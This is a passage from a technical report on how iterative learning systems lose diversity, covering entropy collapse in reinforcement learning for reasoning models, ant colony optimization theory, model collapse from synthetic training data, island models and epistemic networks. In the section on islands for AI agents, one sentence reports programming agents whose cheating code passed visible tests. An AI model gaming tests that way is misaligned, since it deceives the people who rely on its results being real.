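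*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, reports that reasoning models trained without such measures lose most of their entropy early on, while their accuracy rises. Across their experiments, accuracy R and entropy H followed the relationship

R = −A × e^H + B

where A and B are constants fitted to each case. Accuracy can then rise no further than B − A, which the model reaches when no entropy is left. In effect, the model trades variety for accuracy until it runs out of variety.

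An ordinary entropy bonus was hard to tune in these experiments. Small bonuses barely slowed the loss of entropy, a larger one made entropy rise sharply, and one that kept entropy steady didn't improve accuracy over ordinary training. Cui and colleagues got better results by limiting the updates for a small number of word pieces that were already likely and strongly rewarded, since these caused most of the entropy loss. This method limits amplification rather than setting a floor, and its success fits the results from MAX–MIN Ant System, where weaker amplification helped more than the floor did.

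### Training less on what the model already knows

Another approach changes the loss, the penalty a model receives in training when it gives the actual next word piece a low probability. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a model is more confident about text it wrote itself than about text it hasn't seen. Their loss therefore ignores every word piece that the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. This reduces the influence of the model's own most predictable text without anyone having to identify which pages are machine-written.

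The researchers tested the method on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages of training. At each stage after the first, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and they added a new batch of human text, so the human-written share of the training text fell from 100 percent to about one-sixth. The table gives average scores on tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall for models trained on Wikipedia text.

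| Model | Loss | Human text only | After five rounds of rewriting | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | With threshold | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | Ordinary | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | With threshold | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 points |

On these averages, models trained with the new loss had better scores at both points but declined just as much as models trained without it. The new loss therefore did not make them more resistant to generated text.

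A test of factual recall also supports the claim of resistance. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues measured how well the Llama model remembered facts from the first batch of text, which it had rewritten at every stage. With the ordinary loss, accuracy fell below 75 percent between the first and second rewritings, whereas with the threshold this took about three rewritings. The paper reports the improvement as a factor of 2.3 in one place and 1.7 in another. Word frequencies also stayed closer to those of the original text with the threshold. The method seems to delay some losses, but the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, each learning only from its own outputs.

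The threshold must be chosen carefully, as Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues show with a model that fits a bell curve to its own outputs. Suppose biased sampling reduces the variance, the squared width of the curve, by 10 percent in each round. Leaving out the most central outputs widens the curve again. Their formula implies that leaving out the central 10 percent almost exactly cancels the loss, while leaving out the central 20 percent makes the variance grow by 12 percent a round, so it doubles in about six rounds. In their simulation, one threshold delayed collapse, but a slightly lower one could make the variance grow without limit.

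The method may also have a drawback that most of its tests would not detect. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 99 percent of the time. Training raises the model's probability for that word while it is below 90 percent. Above 90 percent, the common word no longer affects training, and the rare exceptions lower its probability. In an idealized model, the probability settles near 90 percent, so the exceptions get about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

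That amounts to a high floor. If a text had 20 such words in a row, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 would get all of them right only 12 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if it had learned the true frequencies. Most of the tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to given texts, so they wouldn't reveal this kind of error in the text it writes.

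## Does slower learning or faster forgetting prevent lock-in?

Neither slower learning nor faster forgetting reliably prevents lock-in. Slower learning delays random drift, but a lead that gets amplified still grows later. Faster forgetting clears out old mistakes if better answers keep turning up. Otherwise, it speeds up the loss of variety. The best speed depends on which solutions an algorithm reinforces and on whether the right answer changes. For AI models, keeping old training data is a form of slow learning. It almost stops drift, but it makes errors in the old data very hard to correct.

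### Two effects of evaporation

Faster evaporation can make stagnation worse, although evaporation has a reputation as a cure because it lets a colony forget its early choices. Evaporation lowers the pheromone on every road by the same fraction, so by itself it doesn't change the ants' choices. New deposits do, and they count for more when less of the old pheromone remains. If the new deposits are on a poor tour, faster evaporation makes the ants more likely to repeat it. The table shows this for the four-town example, after the unlucky first round in which both ants took the 12 km trip.

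| Share that evaporates | Next ant repeats the 12 km trip | Next ant finds the 10 km trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 19% |
| 50% | 73% | 14% |
| 90% | 92% | 4% |

Evaporation helps in the opposite case, when the old pheromone is misleading and the new deposits are better. Suppose a wrong answer has a 99 percent share, and every update from then on favors the right one. The next table compares the calculated time for this correction with the calculated time for drift to halve the expected variety of a neutral choice when one solution is selected per round.

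| Update strength (ρ) | Rounds until the wrong answer falls to 50% | Rounds until drift halves variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 68 | 6,900 |

The correction time is roughly proportional to 1/ρ and the drift time to 1/ρ². Cutting ρ to a tenth makes corrections ten times slower but drift a hundred times slower, so slow updates give the colony much more time to learn before random drift locks it into one option.

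The correction column is optimistic because it assumes that ants keep building the better solution, but in a stagnated colony none do. Faster evaporation then just removes the remaining pheromone from the alternatives sooner. It therefore prevents stagnation only if something else, such as a minimum pheromone level, keeps the alternatives in use.

### How fast can two ants learn?

Theorists have worked out the best update strength for OneMax, the earlier test task in which a solution's score is its number of yeses. Two ants again compete in each round. For each of the n choices, a floor keeps the probability of a yes between 1/n and 1 − 1/n.

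Neumann, Sudholt and Witt proved in *A few ants are enough* (2010) that two ants are sufficient if ρ is small enough. With ρ at about 1/(√n log n), they find the best solution in O(n log n) rounds on average. If ρ is larger than a certain constant divided by log n, the expected time grows exponentially with n. Comparable evolutionary algorithms, which keep no pheromone, need on the order of log n new solutions per round. Neumann and colleagues explain that the memory stored in the pheromone makes up for the small number of ants.

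A rough calculation shows where the first threshold comes from. For any given choice, only about one round in √n is a biased step, in which the algorithm learns, and each such step moves the probability by an amount proportional to ρ. Learning the right answer therefore takes about √n/ρ rounds. Over that many rounds, the random steps add up to a typical distance of

ρ × √(√n/ρ) = √(ρ√n)

With ρ = 1/(√n log n), this distance is 1/√(log n). Movements much larger than this are so rare that probably none of the n choices drifts all the way to "no". With a larger ρ, some choices do reach "no", even though "yes" is always the better answer.

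Sudholt and Witt added a lower bound, which shows what each kind of error costs. The expected time is at least a constant multiple of

√n/ρ + n log n

The first term is the delay caused by slow updates. With 10,000 choices and ignoring all constants, the recommended ρ is about 1/920 and the first term is about 92,000 rounds. Making ρ ten times smaller raises the first term to about 920,000 rounds.

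The second term is the time needed to recover from mistakes. When ρ is too large, the probability of a yes drifts down to its floor of about 1/n for several choices, and waiting for all of them to recover takes on the order of n log n rounds. Raising ρ above the recommended value therefore brings no lasting gain in speed. Near the upper threshold, about 1/9 in this example, the updates become so strong that a few unlucky rounds can undo what the colony has learned.

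Without the floor, these mistakes would be permanent. Sudholt and Witt point out that removing the floor would lock many choices into the wrong answer in the cases where the algorithm is slow.

### An algorithm that fails when it learns too slowly

Neumann and Witt (2007), in *Runtime Analysis of a Simple Ant Colony Optimization Algorithm*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm, the 1-ANT, also solves OneMax, but it takes exponential time when ρ is too small. In their notation, the threshold is around ρ = 1/n. The 1-ANT almost certainly needs exponential time if ρ is smaller than 1/n by a factor of n^ε for any fixed ε > 0, and almost certainly finishes in O(n²) steps if ρ is larger by such a factor.

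Their ρ is on a different scale, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. According to a formula from Doerr, Neumann and colleagues (2007), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the 1-ANT ACO Algorithm*, an update moves the probability of the reinforced answer toward 1 by a fraction

2nρ / (1 − ρ + 2nρ)

of the remaining distance. This fraction is the update strength as defined earlier. At ρ = 1/n it is already about two-thirds. The 1-ANT thus needs strong updates, and the strength of 1/(√n log n) that suits the two ants would make it take exponential time.

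The two ants change the pheromone every round, whatever their scores, while the 1-ANT sends out one ant per round and changes the pheromone only if the new solution is at least as good as the best so far.

Suppose there are 1,000 choices, all starting at a probability of one half, so that an ant scores 500 on average. About one ant in 1,150 scores 550 or more. When one does, a strong update makes similar solutions likely, so later ants can more easily improve on it. A very weak update leaves the average close to 500, and the colony learns nothing more until another ant scores at least 550. If the best score reaches 600 while the average stays near 500, only about one ant in 7 billion will match it. Doerr and colleagues describe this as finding good solutions faster than the pheromone can store them.

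They proved that the 1-ANT fails in the same way on the task where the score is the number of yeses before the first no. Even many restarts don't help there. In *Refined runtime analysis of a basic ant colony optimization algorithm*, Doerr and Johannsen (2007) showed that the runtime on OneMax changes gradually from exponential to polynomial as ρ rises.

*Simple Max-Min Ant Systems and the Optimization of Linear Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Kötzing, Neumann and colleagues, 2011) shows that the problem disappears if ants reinforce the best solution so far in every round, including rounds without an improvement. If nothing better turns up for (ln n)/ρ rounds, all the pheromone values reach their limits. With n = 1,000 choices and ρ = 0.01, this takes about 690 rounds. From then on, each ant copies the best solution and changes each choice with a probability of 1/n, which is enough to find further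 improvements. On every task in which each yes adds a fixed number of points, the expected time to find the best solution is at most O((n³ log n)/ρ), so weak updates slow the search, but not exponentially.

| What the algorithm reinforces | Weak updates | Strong updates |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two new solutions, every round | Slow but reliable | Exponential time |
| A new solution, only if it matches or beats the record | Exponential time | Works |
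| The best solution so far, every round | Slower, at worst in proportion to 1/ρ | Works |

The policy in the last row looks best on these tasks, which have no mediocre solutions that trap the search. On the traveling salesman problems of Stützle and Hoos, however, reinforcing the best tour found so far gave worse results than reinforcing the best tour of each round.

A developer could build something like the 1-ANT by training a model only on answers that match or beat its best so far, and changing it very little each time. The model might then be unable to produce another qualifying answer. This is an analogy, because the theorems cover only independent yes-or-no choices.

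### Drift can speed up a search

Avoiding drift, which all these results treat as the goal, can take far longer than repairing the damage drift causes. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) shows this on one task for the compact genetic algorithm, which stores a probability for each choice and compares two new solutions per round. Wherever the two differ, the algorithm moves the probability by 1/K toward the better solution's answer, so 1/K is the update strength.

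This algorithm works well on OneMax at two values of 1/K. At about 1/(√n log n), it makes hardly any mistakes, while at about 1/log n it makes many and corrects them quickly. Both take on the order of n log n rounds, although for 1/log n researchers have proved this only in a closely related algorithm.

The harder task, Dynamic BinVal, ranks the choices in a new random order of importance every round. The better of two solutions has a yes at the most important choice on which they differ. Yes is still always the better answer, but only that one choice affects the round's outcome, and all the others drift. Early on, about one round in n is informative about a given choice, compared with about one in √n on OneMax.

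With so little information, drift stays under control only if the update strength is well below 1/n. Florescu and colleagues proved that the search then takes more than n² rounds. With strong updates, at about 1/(log n)², many choices drift to the wrong answer, but the search still finishes in time proportional to n, apart from powers of log n. The proved bound includes a factor of (log n)¹⁶, so it is useless for tasks of realistic size, but their simulations support the finding that strong updates are faster.

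The fast setting depends on a floor, because a choice that has drifted to "no" can recover only if "yes" still comes up sometimes. It also depends on a task in which each correction helps by itself. Florescu and colleagues mention another test task on which the cautious setting did better for some parameters, and they don't claim that strong updates are generally better.

### Slowing down over time

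An algorithm doesn't have to keep the same update strength throughout. Walter Gutjahr proposed an ant algorithm whose evaporation rate falls as the search goes on, and proved that with a suitable schedule the ants find a best solution with probability 1. Manthey and colleagues proved this for a slightly faster schedule, in which the rate in round k is

ρ(k) = α/k

Here α has to be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest number of steps in a best solution. (This α has nothing to do with the exponent in Ant System.)

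With a constant rate of 0.1, a road that no ant has reinforced for 1,000 rounds keeps less than 10^−45 of its pheromone. The chance of an ant taking it is then so small that, even over an endless run, the expected number of further visits may be less than one. Under the falling schedule, the pheromone declines roughly as k^(−α), which is slow enough for the chances of building the whole solution to add up to infinity.

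The guarantee requires the ants to learn very slowly. If a best solution has ten steps, α has to be below 0.05. With α = 0.04, an unused road still has a calculated 74 percent of its original pheromone after 1,000 rounds and 56 percent after a million. Learning this slowly keeps every option open, but it also keeps the search close to random.

Manthey and colleagues also analyzed such schedules on the shortest-route problem described earlier, again with one ant starting from each place. They constructed maps with n places on which the ants need at least 2^(c√n) rounds, for some constant c, to find all the shortest routes. This holds whenever the rate falls as a fixed power of the round number. With constant evaporation and a slowly falling floor, the same ants need only polynomial time, so lowering the floor is much safer than lowering the evaporation rate, at least on this problem.

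### When the best answer changes

In a changing problem, yesterday's best solution may be today's mistake, and a colony that never forgets can't follow. Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann (2018), in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, review what theorists have proved about this. One result concerns shortest routes on a map that changes once. The expected number of rounds until the ants have found all the new routes is at most a constant multiple of

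ℓ\*/τmin + ℓ × ln(τmax/τmin)/ρ

where ℓ is the largest number of roads on any shortest route in the new map, ℓ\* is the smaller of ℓ and log n, and τmin and τmax are the pheromone limits.

The second term is the time needed to forget. If τmax is 1,600 times τmin, as in the earlier example of a 100-town tour, an old trail takes about 74 rounds to fade from the upper limit to the lower one at ρ = 0.1, and about 740 at ρ = 0.01. The bound includes this time once for every road on the longest route, because ants farther from the destination may have to wait for those nearer to it.

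The first term, the time needed to discover the new roads, depends on the floor τmin but not on ρ. Even with ρ = 1, when the colony forgets everything except the latest best solution, the search can still take time proportional to ℓ/τmin. Faster forgetting therefore helps only until discovery becomes the main limit on search time.

Forgetting can also be too fast. Roostapour and colleagues describe a test problem called MAZE, in which parts of the scoring rule keep switching back and forth. A simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps only one solution almost certainly loses track of the best answer, but an ant algorithm can follow it if ρ is about 1/n. This is probably because the colony averages over roughly the last n rounds, so it favors the answer that is better most of the time instead of reacting to each switch.

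Some changes can't be handled at any update strength. The review cites a proof that, when a map alternates between two simple sets of distances, the colony would need an exponential number of ants to have a reasonable chance of building a best solution in every round.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

For AI models, the counterpart of evaporation is discarding old training data. Training each model only on the newest outputs gives an update strength of 1, while keeping all the data makes the update strength fall over time. If a pool starts with 100 real items and grows by 100 generated items a round, the newest 100 make up half of the pool after the first round, a third after the second and 1/(k + 1) after round k. This is a falling evaporation schedule like Gutjahr's, with a faster start.

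The drift formula from earlier, in which each round removes a fraction ρ²/μ of expected variety, gives the loss. Here μ is 100 and ρ is 1/(k + 1), so round k removes 1/(100(k + 1)²). Over all future rounds, the losses add up to at most

(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...)/100 = (π²/6 − 1)/100

or just under 0.65 percent. If each round replaces the pool with 100 new outputs instead, expected variety falls by 1 percent per round and eventually to zero.

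The table compares calculated figures for four policies under pure drift. In the third, the pool keeps growing, but each model trains on only 100 items drawn at random from it. In the fourth, each round's outputs replace the pool, but their number grows with the square of the round number.

| Policy | Items stored after 100 rounds | Items the next model trains on | Variety lost from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
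| Replace, 100 outputs a round | 100 | 100 | 63% |
| Accumulate, train on everything | 10,100 | 10,100 | 0.6% |
| Accumulate, train on 100 items | 10,100 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Replace, 100k² outputs in round k | 1 million | 1 million | 1.6% |

Both accumulating policies protect variety well, even though only 1 percent of the pool is real after about 100 rounds. Training on everything requires more computation for each new model. A fixed training budget avoids this increase, but each model then has about 1 percent less variety than the pool and misses many of the pool's rare items. The last policy shows that producing more new outputs is a wasteful way to fight drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which analyzes how much data each round needs, likewise notes that larger synthetic samples require more computation. It adds that a biased training method speeds up collapse,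 an effect that the drift calculations in this report leave out.

Research on accumulation began as a response to the early experiments on model collapse, in which each model's outputs replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two policies for linear regression. A model trained on real data has an expected error of

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

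where T is the number of data points, d is the number of inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. Under replacement, every round adds another error of the same size, so ten rounds multiply it by ten. Under accumulation, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its error counts for 1/k² as much. The total never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6

or about 1.64 times the error of the first model. Dey and Donoho extended this bound in 2024 to a broad family of standard statistical models. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast, with errors that kept growing under replacement and leveled off under accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues then tested a growing pool with a fixed training budget, also in 2024, and saw slow, gradual deterioration.

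### What accumulation doesn't fix

Accumulation slows amplification but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of two equally good answers and a sampling temperature of 0.8, replacement makes a tiny lead ten times as large in about ten rounds. In the pool that grows by 100 items a round, the lead grows in round k by a factor of only 1 + 0.25/(k + 1), so the same growth takes roughly 16,000 rounds. But the lead keeps growing until one answer dominates. Similarly, in Rubin's theorem about the two bridges, the colony ends up on one bridge even though no scent evaporates.

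The delay also depends on how fast the pool grows. If each round adds as many outputs as the pool already contains, the update strength stays at one half, and the lead grows by 12.5 percent a round, becoming ten times as large in about 20 rounds. A developer who keeps all the old data could therefore still see rapid lock-in if the amount of machine-written text grew fast enough.

Accumulation is most harmful when the old data are wrong. Suppose a fact changes after 100 rounds, when every item in the pool gives the old answer. From then on, people write 10 percent of each new batch and always give the new answer, while models write the rest and repeat each answer in proportion to its share of the pool. The new answer becomes the majority after seven rounds under replacement, but after about 100,000 rounds under accumulation, because the old items remain and the models keep producing more like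 them.

Deleting the outdated items would fix this immediately and leave everything else in place, but someone has to know which items are wrong. Dates and sources would help identify them, so a developer who accumulates data has a good reason to store both.

### Is collapse a realistic threat?

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice, partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists at least four: errors that grow without limit, outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and flaws that build up from one model to the next. The bound of π²/6 rules out only the unlimited growth of errors.

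Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that predictions of catastrophe often assume developers throw away their old data. If they do, the share of real data drops to zero after the first round. If they keep the old data and add new AI text each round, the share still approaches zero, but gradually, and error probably stays bounded. In some cases, error stays bounded only if the amount of new AI text per round doesn't grow too quickly.

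Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues disagree, arguing that mixing in real data can't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Ott reports their finding that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, and that the harm can be greater for larger models, at least while they are too small to fit all their training data exactly.

Both sides can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone estimates an average from N measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.1 percent of them come from an instrument that reads 1 too high. The expected squared error is about

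1/N + 0.001²

More data clearly help up to about a million measurements. Beyond that, the error levels off near one in a million, however much data arrives. This is not collapse by the standard of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the error never grows. Dohmatob and colleagues judge by whether more data still reduce the error, and here the small contamination has stopped that improvement. Their standard matters more to a developer who relies on ever larger datasets.

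Developers tend to reuse old data and add newer web pages, so accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this point to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and said that accumulation slows the deterioration. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* study that made collapse widely known, told the magazine that the problem deserved attention but wasn't an imminent disaster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training mixture as the standard remedy.

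The more likely problems are less dramatic. Yunzhen Feng, who led the study of verifiers described earlier, told the magazine that a model trained on a careless mixture of real and synthetic data can still perform as well as one trained on real data, but only with much more data, computing power and money. Koyejo was concerned that models could lose information about smaller groups of people, who appear in little of the data to begin with. Diyi Yang, also at Stanford, said very little research had examined how collapse affects diversity, in part because the developers of large models don't disclose enough about their training.

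## Does separating models or rewarding difference preserve diversity?

Separating models and rewarding difference can both preserve diversity, but each fails easily. Separate groups all copy the same lucky early solution if they exchange solutions too soon, and most are already stuck if they wait too long. Models can often earn a reward for difference by making trivial changes, so the reward works only if it measures differences that matter.

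### Searching apart

Island methods divide a search among separate groups, called islands, that exchange solutions at intervals. They come from evolutionary algorithms, which are search programs that keep a population of solutions, make slightly changed copies and drop the worst. In the simplest version, each island holds one solution and sends a copy to the islands linked to it at every exchange. An island that receives a better solution replaces its own with it.

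Lässig and Sudholt (2013), in *Design and analysis of migration in parallel evolutionary algorithms*, constructed a problem that islands (separate populations) that sometimes exchange solutions solve quickly, while one mixed population and fully isolated islands both fail. A solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, divided into blocks. Each block is scored by the length of the run of identical answers at its left end, so yeses and noes look equally good at first. But noes stop counting after a limit (10 in the experiments, which used blocks of 100 choices). The next block counts only once the current one is all yeses.

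A search therefore has to guess at the start of every block. If it collects 10 noes, it is stuck, because it would have to change all 10 at once to make progress. With ten blocks, a single island guesses right on every block about once in 1,024 attempts.

A mixed population does no better, because drift soon removes one of the two starts. Copies of whichever solution gets ahead fill the population, so all members make the same choice. Such a population should complete one block on average and stop at a score of about 110 out of 1,000. Thirty-two isolated islands make 32 independent attempts, so about 3 percent of runs should succeed. The experiments, with 1,000 runs for each arrangement, came close to both figures.

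| Arrangement of 32 solutions | Links per island | Successful runs | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed population | – | 0% | 114 |
| Isolated islands | 0 | 3.8% | 550 |
| Ring | 2 | 99.5% | 999 |
| Grid with joined edges | 4 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Five-dimensional cube | 5 | 65.1% | 907 |
| All islands linked | 31 | 32.7% | 651 |

The linked islands exchanged solutions every 50,000 rounds, roughly the time it takes to complete a block, starting halfway through the first block. By then, islands that had chosen noes were stuck at 10 points, while the others had about 50. About half of the islands went wrong in each block, and the exchange replaced their solutions with better ones.

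Lässig and Sudholt attribute the weaker results of the cube and the fully linked islands to badly timed exchanges, which spread a mistake faster when there are more links. But random networks that linked each island to eight others succeeded in every run, so the number of links can't be the whole explanation.

The theorem shows that, for a problem with n choices and suitable settings, linked islands almost certainly find the best solution in time proportional to n², while a mixed population and isolated islands almost certainly need exponential time. In the main version of the proof, every small group of islands must have links to more than twice as many islands, to make up for the half that go wrong in each block. The proof also limits the number of blocks to n^(1/6)/16, so a problem with ten blocks would need about 17 trillion choices. The experiments are important evidence because they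 show the same advantage with only 1,000 choices.

Islands use more computing per round, since the 32 islands made 32 new solutions each time while the mixed population made one. More time wouldn't have helped the mixed population here, but on a problem without dead ends, the islands would duplicate much of each other's work.

### When to exchange

If islands exchange solutions too often, one island's early lead spreads to all the others before they make any progress of their own. Lässig and Sudholt proved that islands then fail like a mixed population. This happens if the number of rounds between exchanges is at most about n/(md), where n is the number of choices, m is the number of islands, and d is the number of links separating the two farthest islands. For 1,000 choices and 32 fully linked islands, that is about 30 rounds, ignoring constants.

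If islands exchange solutions too rarely, each has to get several blocks right in a row by luck. Suppose 32 islands exchange once every five blocks. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so on average one island is still making progress. If all the islands are linked, it can pass its solution to the other 31. On a ring, it can pass its solution only to its two neighbors, and the calculated chance that at least one of these three gets the next five blocks right is 9 percent. Rare exchanges therefore need denser links. In the experiments, the ring did better than the fully linked islands when exchanges were up to about 130,000 rounds apart, and worse when they were between about 220,000 and 450,000 rounds apart.

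Islands also need time apart because an exchanged solution includes choices for later blocks that don't count yet. Islands that copy it would all start the next block the same way, and random changes have to erase this similarity first. After t rounds of changes, a copied choice still has its original value with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2/n)^t

With n = 1,000, this is 57 percent after 1,000 rounds and almost exactly 50 percent after 5,000. Language models may not regain independence so easily, because a model that learns from another's outputs can also pick up habits that don't affect its score, and further training has no obvious tendency to randomize those habits.

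Separation can help even if the islands never exchange anything. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes a program that looks for a route along every road of a map exactly once. The map consists of two loops that meet at one point. When the program first reaches that point, it makes a bad choice one time in three, and recovering from it takes on the order of m⁴ rounds, where m is the number of roads. After a good choice, m³ rounds are enough. With several islands, only one has to choose well, so the expected time for k islands is on the order of

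m³ + m⁴/3^k

For 81 roads, and ignoring constants, going from one island to four cuts the number of rounds from about 15 million to about 1 million, so the total work falls even though each round takes four times as much. If the islands exchange too often, the first one to reach the meeting point can pass its choice to all the others, and nearly all of the benefit disappears.

The interval between exchanges also matters when the problem changes over time. Lissovoi and Witt (2017) proved this for MAZE, a test problem whose scoring rule keeps switching, in *A Runtime Analysis of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Optimization*. Islands that exchange in every round lose track of the best answer, even if there are almost as many islands as choices. If the interval is right, a number of islands proportional to log n, where n is the number of choices, can follow the answer.

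Developers rarely know the right interval in advance. *Design and Analysis of Schemes for Adapting Migration Intervals* (Mambrini and Sudholt, 2015) proposes schemes that automatically lengthen the interval while the search finds no improvement and shorten it after a success. Longer intervals reduce communication, and shorter ones spread new solutions quickly. On a problem like the one with blocks, however, quick spreading could also pass on a solution that is ahead early but turns out to be a dead end.

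A developer could try islands with AI agents by giving each group its own record and occasionally copying the best entries between groups. This would help only if the score used to pick those entries favors the right ones. In Vaid's programming teams, programs that cheated passed the visible tests and correct programs didn't, so exchanging top-scoring code would have spread cheating between groups. Most experiments with models that retrain have used the shortest possible interval between exchanges. Hodel and West's sixteen models, for example, started with different portions of the data but pooled their outputs in every round.

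### Sparse links between researchers

Social scientists and philosophers have asked whether human communities also do better with fewer links. In Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated agents worked on a complex problem and imitated others who were more successful. Networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because agents in slower networks explored more thoroughly.

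Fast communication can do harm even if everyone shares honest evidence and reasons correctly about it. Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. A new treatment is better than the old one, but nobody knows this yet, and each researcher works on whichever treatment seems more promising. The two who test the new treatment both get slightly discouraging results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better.

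| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Tests the new treatment | Belief after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | No | 18% |
| B | 49% | No | 30% |
| C | 51% | Yes | 32% |
| D | 66% | Yes | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. Working on it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 16 percent. If D hadn't heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 56 percent, and D would have kept testing.

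In an information cascade, agents can correct the group by sharing their test results as well as their choices. These researchers already share all their results, but they stop producing new ones.

Zollman simulated groups of researchers connected in a ring, in a ring with one member linked to everyone, and in a complete network. At every group size tested, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment but the slowest to do so, while the complete network was the fastest and least reliable. The same trade-off between speed and reliability appeared across all possible networks of three to six researchers.

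Sparse links helped only on hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's two treatments had success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. By calculation, when a researcher treats 1,000 patients in a round, the better treatment succeeds with fewer than half of them in about 46 percent of rounds. If its success rate is 52.5 percent, this happens in only about 5 percent of rounds. In simulations with that success rate, the ring's advantage disappeared in groups of ten.

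Larger groups also gained little from sparse links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network found it 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds. The ring's gain of less than one percentage point would justify a search about a hundred times as long only if that gain mattered a great deal to the community.

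Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. In groups of eight, the ring did better when researchers explored this way 5 percent of the time, and the complete network did better at 35 percent. Like a floor, exploration keeps producing evidence about the unpopular option, so sharing gives everyone more information without ending the search. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore consider stubborn or exploratory researchers, or higher standards of evidence, a better remedy than withholding data. For AI agents, this would mean assigning some to test unpopular options and letting all of them read the results.

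Evidence from people is more limited. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments that give some evidence of a similar effect. In one, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), groups with fewer links seemed to do better on harder searches. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members try to sway the community toward their own view and better-connected networks do better.

The speed of a search matters as well as whether it eventually finds the truth, because people are worse off while they wait. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in *Experimentation in Networks*, analyze a model in which one success proves that a new option works. Members of denser networks know less in the long run, but welfare is highest at an intermediate density. An intermediate density may also suit AI systems. The connectedness bound described earlier shows how much difference between models a network can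 preserve, but not whether that difference is worth the delay.

### Rewarding solutions for being different

A program can also protect variety within a single population by changing how solutions compete. In fitness sharing, similar solutions divide their score, or "fitness". In crowding, a new solution competes only with its parent, so it can't replace an unrelated one.

Friedrich, Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt compared such rules in 2009 on TwoMax, a problem with two equal peaks. A solution consists of n yes-or-no choices, and its score is the number of yeses or the number of noes, whichever is larger. The peaks are all yeses and all noes. The table shows these results and later ones, as Sudholt presents them, for finding both peaks with a population of N solutions.

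| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Almost always loses one peak |
| No exact copies | Almost always loses one peak |
| No two solutions with the same score | Almost always loses one peak |
| Crowding | Finds both with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2^(N−1) |
| Fitness sharing, N = 2 | Fails more than half of the time |
| Fitness sharing, N of 3 or more | Finds both in expected time of order N × n log n |

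The first two results require a population that is small compared with n. Without any rule, the first solution to reach a peak soon fills the population with its copies, and the solutions still climbing the other hill disappear. With 30 choices, moving from one peak to the other then requires changing all 30 at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^44.

Banning exact copies barely helps, because near-copies fill the population just as well. The all-no solution has 30 neighbors with a single yes. They are all different and each scores 29, but none is usefully closer to the other peak.

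Banning equal scores fails because it makes solutions on the two hills compete. A solution with 3 yeses and one with 27 both score 27, so only one can stay. The hill whose peak the program reached first has an advantage. For example, a solution with 2 yeses can drop to a score of 27 through any of 28 single changes, while a solution with 26 yeses can climb to 27 through only 4.

Crowding works because it splits the population into separate lineages. Each lineage is equally likely to end at either peak, so ten lineages find both with a probability of 99.8 percent. However, about five of the ten end at each peak, which duplicates work, and good solutions never spread between lineages. Crowding amounts to isolated islands with one solution each, so it would fail on the problem with blocks, as isolated islands do.

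Fitness sharing compares each solution with the whole population. Its shared score is

score / (sum of its similarities to all solutions, including itself)

For TwoMax, similarity is 1 if two solutions have the same number of yeses and falls evenly to 0 as the difference grows to half the number of choices. Suppose there are 100 choices and the population has two copies of the all-no solution and one solution with 80 yeses. Each copy has a shared score of 100/2 = 50, while the third solution keeps its full 80, so if one solution must be removed, it will be a copy.

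Early in a search, sharing offers less protection because the solutions are still similar. Suppose there are only two solutions, with a similarity of 0.76. One has 40 yeses and scores 60, and the other scores 52. If the first is copied, the two copies each have a shared score of 21.7 and the other solution has 20.6, so the other solution drops out. This is one reason a population of two often fails.

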